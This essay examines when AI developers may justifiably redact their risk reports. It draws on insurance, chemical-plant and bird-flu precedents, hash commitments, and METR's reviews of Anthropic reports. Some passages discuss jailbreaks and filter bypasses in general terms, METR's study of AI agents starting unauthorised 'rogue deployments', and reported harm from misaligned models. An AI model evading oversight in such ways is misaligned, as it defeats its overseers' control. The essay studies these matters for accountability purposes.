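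No developer seems to have given the risk of alarming the public as its reason for a redaction, and none of the rules on redaction lists it. Developers could still be redacting for that reason without saying so, since saying so would alarm people and a broad label such as "public safety" would be easy to use instead.

### After the bad news of 2026

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment and admitted that some of its biological weapons filters had been off for months. No visible exodus followed. Its revenue rose from $11.56 billion in April to June to $16.96 billion in July to September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz considers this growth slow by Anthropic's standards, and blames disappointing models, a problem with data retention and perhaps the time of year. He doesn't mention the Risk Report. In November, Anthropic's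 shares closed their first day of trading 17% above the offer price while American share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

Critics responded more harshly to OpenAI's bad news, though partly because they wanted more disclosure. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, published on 25 September, OpenAI described harm its models may have done to others and said it had notified dozens of third parties. In *OpenAI’s epic meltdown*, Marcus (2026) accused the company of stalling, calling attacks "interactions" and failing to say how many incidents there had been. Redacting such details to avoid alarm might therefore increase it.

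Publishing bad news can still hurt a developer in court. Moran reports that advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Although a lawsuit over real dangers isn't a run, it gives developers a motive to withhold their own findings, which might help to prove what they knew.

These reactions are weak evidence about the effect of worse news. They come from a few months in which demand for AI was growing quickly, and no developer had to report that its model had caused a mass killing. Customers also bear little of the risk, so their calm doesn't mean the public was safe.

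The run argument therefore justifies much less withholding by AI developers than by insurers. It might justify briefly delaying an announcement while the authorities prepare, or withholding some details of an unreleased model during a close race. Governments should still have access to those details, because they would need to know how close the race was when deciding whether to slow it.

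## Details that could help someone misuse a model

Even a developer that doesn't have to fear a run may have good reason to leave details out of its risk report if someone could use them to hurt people. This danger is one kind of information hazard, a term Bostrom (2011) introduced in *Information Hazards* for a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

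This definition is broad. Bostrom's types include the risk that a competitor learns something useful, the risk that another firm obtains one's intellectual property, and an "embarrassment hazard". A developer that calls a passage an information hazard therefore hasn't yet explained why it removed the passage. Misuse hazard is the narrower danger that published information helps someone cause harm with a model or get round its safeguards.

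Bostrom also distinguishes ways in which information can be dangerous. A data hazard is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard is a general idea, which may be all that a capable person needs. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something that may already be public. An attacker has to search through many ways to do harm to find a good one, and a report that singles out the best saves the attacker that search.

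An insurer's solvency and financial condition report (SFCR) contains almost no information that could help someone cause harm, because its figures are mostly totals. There are a few exceptions. Kidnappers could use information about who has ransom cover, and hackers could use information about how much a victim's cyber policy will pay. But the SFCR has no heading for individual policies, and if a figure did reveal one, the insurer could cite its duty of secrecy to the policyholder as grounds for withholding it. Insurance is therefore not a real test of withholding information to prevent misuse, and software security, chemical plants and virology are better comparisons.

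### What the argument needs

A developer that withholds a detail because of misuse hazard relies on four premises:

1. The detail adds something to what an attacker can do.
2. The attacker couldn't easily get it elsewhere.
3. Defenders and overseers would gain less from it than attackers would.
4. Withholding it works for long enough to matter.

One objection to the first premise is that most attackers couldn't use the detail. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication mainly helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A state weapons programme may be able to discover the detail without help, while an angry teenager may be unable to apply it.

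The objection is weaker for AI than for most science, because the model can supply some of the missing skill. A novice who may get nowhere with a virology paper can copy a prompt that gets past a model's filter, even without understanding why it works, and then ask the model to explain the rest. Descriptions of defences can also help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe mention Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles and could also detect them. When its makers used the detector to remove the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

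The second premise fails if attackers would get the detail anyway. When OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students built and published their own version, partly to show that a malicious group could have done the same. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider all possible wrongdoers, not only the most capable. They also argue that researchers should ask which decision would be best if the whole field adopted it, rather than use the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing.

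They would also disregard the argument that a publication adds little to what is already in print. That makes sense for research, where many small additions can build up to a dangerous ability, but it goes too far for a risk report. If a trick for getting past a filter has been on a public forum for a month, the developer can hardly claim that its report would reveal the trick. The attention hazard remains, but the developer can reduce it by discussing the trick without repeating it or saying where to find it.

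### Who gains more from disclosure

The third premise compares two effects. The legal scholar Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, starts from two slogans that can't both be right everywhere. Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. He sorts disclosures by how much they help each side:

| | **Helps defenders little** | **Helps defenders a lot** |
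|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Under Swire's model, openness helps defenders most when there are many of them, nobody can reach them without also reaching attackers, and no central authority can make them adopt a fix. None of these conditions holds for a flaw in the filter of a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The developer already knows about the flaw and can repair it for every user at once, so the flaw belongs in the military box. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, thousands of strangers run their own copies and have to protect themselves. The same flaw then moves towards the information sharing box, where the decision to publish is hardest because publication helps both sides a lot.

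Shevlane and Dafoe add that some weaknesses are hard to fix. Programmers can often patch software within weeks and send the patch out automatically. But in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Similarly, some viruses have no vaccine, and criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's trust in voices they know. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

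A finding about biological weapons can contain both kinds of weakness, because the developer can repair a faulty filter but not human biology. It could publish an account of the filter's fault after fixing it, but the scientific details the filter was meant to block might stay dangerous for decades.

The strongest objection to the third premise is that it leaves out the main purpose of a risk report. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately measure only the effect on security. They acknowledge that openness has other benefits, including some transparency about what laboratories are doing, which is needed to hold them to account. Swire's defenders are people who fix things, whereas readers of a risk report mostly can't, but may want to know whether to trust the developer, use its model or regulate it. A detail that doesn't help anyone fix a problem can still be the best evidence that the safeguards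 are poor.

### How long secrecy lasts

Swire argues that secrecy works best against a first attack. An army that enters a hidden minefield loses soldiers before it learns where the mines are. A hacker loses almost nothing by probing a firewall thousands of times and can learn from each failure, so hiding the firewall's weaknesses protects it less. A public AI model is more like the firewall, although a developer can make probing harder by closing the accounts of people who try it.

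Suppose outsiders have a 5% chance each week of finding a particular way round a filter. The chance that the method is still secret after *n* weeks is 0.95^*n*. After four weeks that is 81%, so withholding the detail during a four-week repair is well worth doing. After a year it is 7%. If the weekly chance is 30%, because many people are trying, the chance after four weeks is only 24%. Secrecy can give a developer time to fix a flaw, but it is a poor substitute for fixing it. A developer that still withholds details of a year-old flaw because they could be misused should have to explain why it hasn't fixed the flaw.

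Secrecy can also attract the people it is meant to stop, because, as Bostrom warns, an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. His example of clumsy suppression is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. But this is a weak argument against marking redactions in a risk report, since anyone who attacks AI models already assumes that they have flaws, and labelling a gap "public safety" doesn't reveal where those flaws are.

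### One finding at five levels of detail

Suppose a developer tests whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer concludes that it could, and also discovers a way around the filter meant to prevent this. The developer could report these findings at five levels of detail, each adding to the one before.

| **What the report adds** | **Extra help to an attacker** | **Extra help to a reader** |
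|---|---|---|
| **The model crossed a danger threshold** | Very little: it suggests which model to try | A verdict, but no way to check it |
| **The score** | Very little, unless broken down by topic | Some, if there is a human score to compare |
| **The design of the test** | Little, if the dangerous questions stay secret | A lot: it shows what the score means |
| **How testers drew out the ability** | Anything from none to a lot | A lot: it shows whether the score is too low |
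| **The weak point in the safeguards** | A lot, until the developer repairs it | Little beyond its severity and whether it is fixed |

If a report says only whether a model has crossed a threshold, how much readers learn depends on what the threshold means. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The second covers models that could stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists on a well-resourced team. A reader who learns which threshold a model has crossed knows what sort of attacker to worry about. But Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

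A benchmark score means little without a comparison. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked at Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with people. They added human experts' scores and found that the model did better than the experts on three tests and plausibly as well on the other three, though one of the six comparisons is rough because the experts took a harder version of the test. Including the human scores would considerably change how readers see the results without teaching an attacker much.

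The design of a test can matter just as much. OpenAI's report on its o3 model included a test of fixing problems in virology experiments, using a version with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which required them to pick out every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only the first result would think that o3 was no more dangerous than o1. A developer could explain the difference in one sentence about the format, without including any virology.

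Some of the test questions would be dangerous to print, and all of them would lose value if future models trained on them. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer can still publish a single example with the dangerous parts removed. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project.

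### Where the danger rises

At the fourth level, a report describes elicitation, meaning what testers did to get the model's best performance. They might let the model use tools, give it several attempts, or train it further. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that some of these techniques can, on their own, raise a model's scores to rival those of a much larger model. A low score is therefore weak evidence of safety if the testers put little effort into elicitation, so readers need to know how much they did.

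Much of that information is harmless. A developer can publish how many people worked on elicitation and for how long, how many attempts the model had, and what kinds of tools it could use. The hazard lies mainly in the particular prompts that overcame the model's refusals. A developer can avoid most of this problem by testing a version of the model that it has trained not to refuse. It can then report what the model is able to do without having had to invent a trick that works on the public version, and outsiders can't get hold of the version it tested. (The special training can sometimes make the model perform a little worse, which the developer should mention.)

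Publishing a specific weakness in a model's safeguards is the hardest disclosure to justify, because an attacker could use it immediately. Readers mostly need to know how serious the weakness was, how long testers took to find it, whether similar ones keep appearing, and when the developer fixed it. The safeguards are worse if testers needed an hour than if they needed three months, and the report can give that time without describing the method.

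The higher of the five levels aren't always more dangerous than the lower ones. One uncensored test question could do more harm than a general account of elicitation. Items that are harmless alone can also be harmful together. If a developer publishes separate scores for every stage of making a weapon, for instance, an attacker can see where the model would help most. The developer could combine the scores to avoid this. Even so, the danger of misuse justifies removing parts of the third and fourth levels and most of the fifth, but it gives almost no support for withholding a verdict, an overall score or the format of a test.

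### What STREAM asks developers to publish

McCaslin and colleagues have turned similar judgements into a reporting standard called STREAM. After consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, they drew up 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. The criteria cover the threat a test addresses, how the test was built, elicitation, the results, the human comparison and the conclusions. A developer gets one point for satisfying a criterion and half a point for partly satisfying it. The points measure the quality of the reporting, so a candid report on a dangerous model could score well.

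STREAM asks developers to redact hazardous details from sample questions and publish the rest. Its invented example removes the pathogen's name and all the laboratory steps, but keeps the question's structure, the approximate length of each missing passage and the question's difficulty relative to the others. Developers can leave out details they can't usefully redact, such as how testers defeated a safeguard, without losing points if they show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

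This is a sensible compromise, because developers can no longer use a dangerous detail as an excuse to say nothing. But STREAM also accepts that developers shouldn't have to reveal "proprietary methods", and its exemption covers any sensitive information. Readers who are told that an institute has seen the missing text still won't know whether it was dangerous or only commercially valuable, unless the institute says which.

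Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, which the companies had published before the standard existed. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight received full credit for at least one test in at least one report, eight received partial credit at most, and seven received none. On its best-scoring test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report 5 of 19.

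Concern about misuse could explain some of the gaps. None of the reports gave a sample question or a full account of elicitation, and a cautious developer might have hesitated to publish either. But none of them clearly stated what results would have changed the developer's conclusion, and it is hard to see how that information, or the missing human scores, could help anyone build a weapon. Reed and colleagues think developers could fill many of the gaps by copying one another's practice or summarising the original paper on a test, which suggests that the gaps come more from haste or habit than from caution.

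Their comparison doesn't show whether the 2026 system cards are better. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report draws heavily on its system cards. In the report's summary, Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.6 has "high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge" but couldn't yet help a well-resourced team make novel weapons. It rates the risk from existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible.

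The February report also describes safeguards in general terms. Anthropic lists real-time filters, rewards for outsiders who find ways past them, checks on customers exempt from them, and searches for "universal jailbreaks", which are methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. One section covers how available the most effective jailbreaks are and how Anthropic deals with them. This is the right level of detail for a public account of a weak point because readers can learn how well the safeguards work without learning how to bypass them.

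### Sealing a text that isn't safe to publish

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found large numbers of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, most of them still unpatched. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, but without them outsiders had little evidence for judging the claim. Anthropic described some flaws that were already fixed. For some of the others, it told the people responsible for the software and published only a cryptographic commitment to the withheld text.

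To make a commitment of this kind, the developer runs the secret text through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to a long, unpredictable text, or find a different text that produces the same string. When the developer later releases the text, anyone can run it through the same function and check that the result matches the published string.

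If the secret is short, a reader could guess it and use the method to confirm the guess. For example, if a developer seals the sentence "The filter failed on 12% of requests," a reader could run the same sentence through the function with every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the sentence before sealing it, then revealing both later.

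A matching string proves that the developer had that exact text on the day it published the commitment, but not that the text is true or that the developer sealed everything it should have. A dishonest developer could seal two contradictory accounts and later reveal the more convenient one, so each redaction should have exactly one commitment next to it. Readers still have to rely on the developer's word until it reveals the text.

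Unpatched software flaws fit the four premises better than most of what a risk report might withhold. An attacker could use the details at once, the people who can fix the software can be told privately, and the danger mostly ends when users install the fix. The second premise is the weakest, because a rival's model might find the same flaws. If a model finds flaws faster than people can fix them, the flaws also have to stay secret longer, which gives others more time to find them.

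Developers could use the same method for ordinary redactions. If Anthropic attached a commitment to a paragraph about a faulty filter and published the paragraph after the repair, readers could check that nobody had softened it in the meantime. If a developer also promised a date for revealing the redacted text, readers would easily notice if it never did.

### Worst-case scenarios for chemical plants

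American chemical plants have faced this problem since the 1990s. Under the Clean Air Act, plants holding large amounts of certain dangerous substances had to file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency by June 1999. Each plan estimated how far a toxic cloud or explosion might reach in the worst case and how many people lived within that distance. The agency had intended to put the plans online, but the FBI and the chemical industry objected that a searchable national collection would let terrorists pick the plant where an attack would kill the most people.

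In August 1999 Congress suspended public access to the scenarios for a year while the government studied its dangers and benefits. Rules that followed in 2000 let people read the scenarios on paper in at least 50 federal reading rooms. Visitors could take notes but not make copies, and could see the plans of only ten plants a month, plus any near their home or work. Congress also required plants to hold public meetings, or in some cases post notices, to explain the local danger. Plants could still publish their own scenarios.

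The government's case for the second premise was doubtful. Many plants are easy to find, and the agency itself offered a free tool for estimating how far a release would spread. But the national list created an attention hazard that no single scenario did, because a terrorist could use it to sort thousands of plants by the number of people at risk. The rules addressed that hazard fairly precisely. Someone who lived beside a plant could still learn about it, but one person copying the whole list ten plants at a time would have needed more than a century.

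Nobody can show that the limits prevented an attack. No terrorist is known to have released a toxic cloud from an American plant since, but there may have been few serious attempts. Any harm from the limits is just as hard to measure, because it depends on which accidents public pressure would have prevented. In 2013 an explosion at a fertiliser plant in West, Texas, killed 15 people. In that case the scope of the plans mattered more than the limits on reading them, because the ammonium nitrate that blew up wasn't on the list of substances the plans had to cover. A neighbour who had visited a reading room would have found no warning of it.

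Risk reports on AI could copy the split between local facts and a national list. For example, a developer might publish its model's overall score but not a ranking of the steps at which the model is most useful to an attacker. Reading rooms would be harder to copy, since people anywhere in the world, not just those living nearby, could claim an interest in an AI model. The plants also had to show the authorities what they kept from the public. In California, a plant can't withhold information for a risk plan from its local regulator by calling it a trade secret, but an AI developer can redact a report without showing anyone the missing text.

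### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December a panel advising the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work.

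Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February, participants at a meeting called by the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the American panel looked at revised versions and changed its mind. It supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

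On the first premise, the panel cited Fouchier's clarification that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, and it no longer thought that the papers would immediately enable misuse. The second premise was weak from the start, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta months earlier and other scientists had already seen the drafts. On the third, supporters of publication argued that health workers could watch for the same mutations in wild viruses. Critics doubted that anyone could do this in time, and six members of the panel still thought Fouchier's paper was too dangerous.

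Redaction also failed because the panel's first plan depended on giving the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them, and the government had no system for doing that. To set one up, the government would have had to decide who qualified in many countries, deal with export controls and freedom of information law, and trust every recipient not to leak the text. Without such a system, redaction would have kept the details from some of the people best placed to use them for defence.

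The outcome doesn't show who was right. Nobody is known to have made a weapon from the papers, but few people have both the skill and the wish to do so, and the papers will remain available to anyone who acquires both. The dispute brought the work far more attention than two technical articles would normally get. It also led the US government to introduce a policy in March 2012 for identifying and reviewing certain dangerous research before scientists had a finished paper.

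When a dangerous detail concerns an AI developer's own filter, the developer has an easier task than the flu panel did. It can fix the filter itself, so it doesn't need to send the detail to hundreds of laboratories, and one or two independent bodies would be enough to check its account. It can arrange that check before the tests begin. But if a test produces something others need for defence, such as evidence of a new biological threat, the developer will face the panel's problem and will need a way to reach health authorities that doesn't depend on its public report.

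## How outsiders check that a redaction is justified

An AI developer might delete a paragraph from its risk report and write "intellectual property" in the gap. The label would be the same whether the paragraph described a training method that took two years to develop or how staff ignored a warning for six weeks, so readers could not tell which it was without seeing the deleted text.

No rule on redaction lists embarrassment as a ground, so a developer that wants to hide an embarrassing fact has to use another ground as a pretext, often without needing to lie. For example, if a paragraph about an ignored warning also mentions the training method, the developer can redact the whole paragraph as "intellectual property", and the label will be accurate for one sentence. Similarly, the American companies that redacted their contracts all gave the same reason, although some seem to have been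 protecting something valuable and others hiding bad news.

An insurer's supervisor can read the secrecy clause and the missing figure before agreeing to the omission. Readers of an AI developer's report need a reviewer to check the redacted material and the reason for redacting it for them, and how much that helps depends on how willing the reviewer is to object.

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 redactions are pretexts. Honest and dishonest redactions carry the same labels, so a reader should put the chance that any one of them is a pretext at 10%. Now a reviewer reads all the missing text. She spots 80 of the pretexts and wrongly objects to 45 of the 900 honest redactions. She passes 875, of which 20 are pretexts, or about 2%. A more reluctant reviewer spots only 30 pretexts and passes every honest redaction. Of the 970 she passes, 70 are pretexts, or about 7%, so her approval should reassure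 readers only a little. (Either reviewer might also deter some pretexts, which these numbers ignore.)

Outsiders can make limited checks on a redaction without seeing the text. If a developer published a filter's failure rate last year but redacts it this year for public safety, outsiders can ask why publishing it would now be dangerous. They can also check whether a rival has published the same kind of detail without apparent harm. These comparisons can give reason to doubt a redaction, but they can't show what it contains.

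### Four questions for a reviewer

Anthropic has no supervisor to ask for permission to redact, so its policy relies on outside reviewers. In a full review under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic shows the reviewers a nearly complete report and asks them to comment publicly on the report's reasoning and redactions. They have to answer four questions about the redactions without revealing the redacted text.

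The table applies those questions to an invented paragraph labelled "intellectual property". In the paragraph, a developer admits that its filter missed 12% of dangerous requests and describes the training shortcut that caused the failure.

| Question | What the reviewer says | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | What kind of material is missing, and how much | One paragraph about testing a safeguard |
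| **Justification** | Whether the published reason is right | Right for the shortcut, wrong for the 12% |
| **Balance** | Whether the redaction fairly weighs the developer's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency | No, because the developer could publish the 12% alone |
| **Materiality** | Whether the missing text matters to any point on which the reviewer disagrees with the report | Yes, if the reviewer doubts that the filter works |

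A reviewer who answers the justification question judges whether the published reason is sound, but a sound reason may not be the real one. The invented paragraph does contain intellectual property, so a careless reviewer could accept that label and leave the 12% hidden. The balance question is more likely to expose a pretext because only "legitimate interests" count, and avoiding embarrassment is hardly one. The reviewer also doesn't have to prove why the developer deleted the paragraph, so the question is easier to apply than EIOPA's old guideline on secrecy clauses, which came to depend on an insurer's motive for signing.

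As worded, the materiality question requires a reviewer to say only whether a redaction matters to her disagreements with the report. She doesn't have to say whether she agrees with a conclusion only because of redacted text, though a public reader would very much like to know.

None of the four questions is directly about whether the developer could have published a summary, but a reviewer can raise this under balance, as METR has done.

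### When Anthropic must ask for a review

Anthropic has to complete a full external review only when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. A report is significantly redacted if it leaves out information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important in judging the overall risk, to the point where someone with only the public version can't meaningfully assess the conclusions. The officer responsible for the policy, the chief executive, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report qualifies. Letting any one of them decide is sensible, but all four belong to Anthropic's own management or governance.

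The other condition, that the model is highly capable, is much harder to meet. It applies only if Anthropic concludes that the model has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. This means either that the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has roughly doubled in pace and automation is a plausible cause. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged the underlying model to be well below its human researchers. A report on that model could therefore have been mostly redacted without triggering a compulsory review.

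The condition also covers only the danger from automated research. Suppose a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, and Anthropic redacted its report so heavily that nobody could judge the safeguards. The policy still wouldn't require an outside review, although the Trust could request one.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, complain that Anthropic decides what to redact, gets independent review only under narrow conditions, and is in effect "grading its own homework". They were writing about an earlier version of the policy, but the criticism still applies. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review. Williams and Freund reply that committing to work with such organisations would encourage people to create them. Their reply is convincing, particularly because METR had already reviewed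 an Anthropic report by then.

Anthropic also relies on its staff, at least 200 of whom can read the full text, to notice excessive redaction. If each independently had a 2% chance of objecting to a redaction made on a pretext, the chance that at least one would object is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. But colleagues don't act independently. They may all assume that somebody else will speak up, and many presumably own shares. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. However, a redaction that hides something embarrassing may not breach the policy, because the policy's list of reasons for redacting is open-ended.

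Access to the full text also seems to have narrowed since February. Under version 3.0, as Williams and Freund describe it, regular-clearance staff received unredacted reports, but version 3.4 guarantees most of these staff only a minimally redacted report.

### Who can be a reviewer

Anthropic chooses its reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust has to approve them. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither can the people who carry out the review or anyone above them. None of these people can have a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid. Anthropic's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it.

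Reviewers promise not to reveal confidential details such as a model's size, architecture and cost. They can publish anything else, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. This freedom matters because a reviewer who asks for a document and doesn't get it can tell the public.

Anthropic can withhold text even from reviewers to comply with a legal prohibition or to preserve its legal rights, for instance where sharing a passage would endanger its right to treat that passage as confidential. It expects to do this rarely, and it rules out withholding text from reviewers merely because the text is sensitive or might leak.

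### METR's review of the pilot report

METR answered the same four questions in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), before they were part of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic gave METR both the complete report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and the version it planned to publish. The redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research.

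Anthropic said it made the redactions to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that the redacted text fitted those reasons, confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, and found the redactions justified on balance. It thought publishing the details would plausibly help competitors, while the benefit to transparency or safety would be small or even negative.

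Two of the withheld items mattered to METR's assessment. One was an estimate of how much more "effective compute" Anthropic had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models. Effective compute adjusts the amount of computation for improvements in training methods, so that models trained in different ways can be compared. The estimate helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4. The other item was details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, which METR needed to decide whether the report's conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1. METR considered both redactions appropriate.

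A redaction that deprives readers of material information can still be justified, because justification depends partly on the harm publication would do. But the American rules on redacting contracts let a company redact only what isn't material to investors. Under those rules, Anthropic would have had to publish its compute estimate or find another way to argue that Opus 4 wasn't a great leap.

Outside review is most useful for redactions of this kind. Readers can't see the estimate, but they learn that somebody outside the company has seen it and still accepts the conclusion. They also have to rely heavily on the reviewer. METR wrote that its agreement about Opus 4.1 was based on redacted information, so readers can't check how it reached that agreement.

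METR had recommended that Anthropic summarise these items. In response, Anthropic said in the final report that it had shared the estimate and some details of the differences. Readers learn from this that the evidence exists, but they would have learned more from a rough range for the increase in compute.

METR also asked about things that weren't in the report. It had Anthropic complete a checklist of assumptions the assessment depended on, but couldn't publish the answers. It asked, too, whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems METR raised. Because METR reviewed drafts, the report already included those fixes when it was published.

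### What METR found in 2026

METR's review of the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 corrected some of Anthropic's labels. METR also thought that Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. Overall, the redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions. Information that Anthropic shared privately and left out of the report entirely sometimes influenced them more.

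Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to count in the newer one's favour. METR learned privately how the scale and training had changed and compared this with its own tests. It concluded that the changes were plausibly too big for Opus 4.5's behaviour to provide strong reassurance. Readers of the public text had no sign that evidence against the argument existed, because Anthropic hadn't redacted anything there. METR said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to include or leave out each privately shared item.

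METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research and development. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in this review, even though it had removed an entire appendix from another part of the same report.

The claim depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was zero. Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

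METR found out in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR also learned that one table in Anthropic's survey asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people towards lower estimates.

METR (2026) concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating a whole field of research since its release.

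METR found the survey error by asking for the records behind a sentence that Anthropic had published in full. Comparing the public report with the unredacted one would not have revealed the error, since both presumably contained it. An insurance supervisor can likewise ask for the contract as well as the insurer's description of it.

Anthropic could veto METR's review or remove sensitive information from it before publication, though METR could have told readers about any removals. Anthropic did neither, and METR wants to end the general veto in future. METR was free throughout to say publicly that a review was under way, so if the review had not appeared, readers would have had good reason to ask why.

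### METR's report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR investigated whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones, but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning, and gave it a wide range of non-public information.

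At the top of the report, METR prints a "redaction summary statement" saying that none of the companies had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. This is somewhat like an auditor's opinion on a set of accounts. Readers can look for it in the same place each time, and METR would qualify it if a company had insisted on hiding something important.

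The statement covers only information important to METR's conclusions, which were about rogue deployments. A company could therefore have withheld a lot about biological weapons without affecting the statement. METR adds that it judged importance subjectively. Companies removed some interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not qualify the statement or mention those removals elsewhere in the report.

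METR also acknowledges that any company could leave the pilot without public notice, for any reason, until it approved the release of its non-public information. By then, METR had prepared a private report on that company, so the company could find out what METR thought of it before deciding whether to stay.

If five companies had joined and the one with the worst private report had left, the public would have seen a report on the same four companies, with the same summary statement. METR doesn't suggest that this happened. But because companies could leave silently, readers can't learn anything from a company's absence, whereas a veto by Anthropic of the earlier review would have left a visible gap.

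METR also says that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected its judgement calls. It set "a relatively high bar" for which redactions to contest, and it tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out a claim it can't defend is ordinary care, but the high bar for contesting redactions is more worrying because it makes METR more like the reluctant reviewer in the example, who approves most redactions made on a pretext.

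A commenter on METR's post argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That seems right while reviews are voluntary. It also makes METR an awkward fit for Anthropic's rule against reviewers who depend on AI companies' continued cooperation, although the rule excludes only those who depend on it "entirely".

Still, the pilot gave METR more independence than its earlier work had. The companies had no right to approve the joint report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. It made minor changes in response, for accuracy or to add information. METR also described its own leniency, which few reviewers do, so readers can decide how far to discount its reassurance.

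### The incident missing from the August report

According to The Next Web, Anthropic had a copy of its Mythos 5 model review a draft of its August 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and the company's codebase, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what Anthropic knew. The review, which took 24 minutes, began by disclosing that a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and it described the text as candid and largely faithful.

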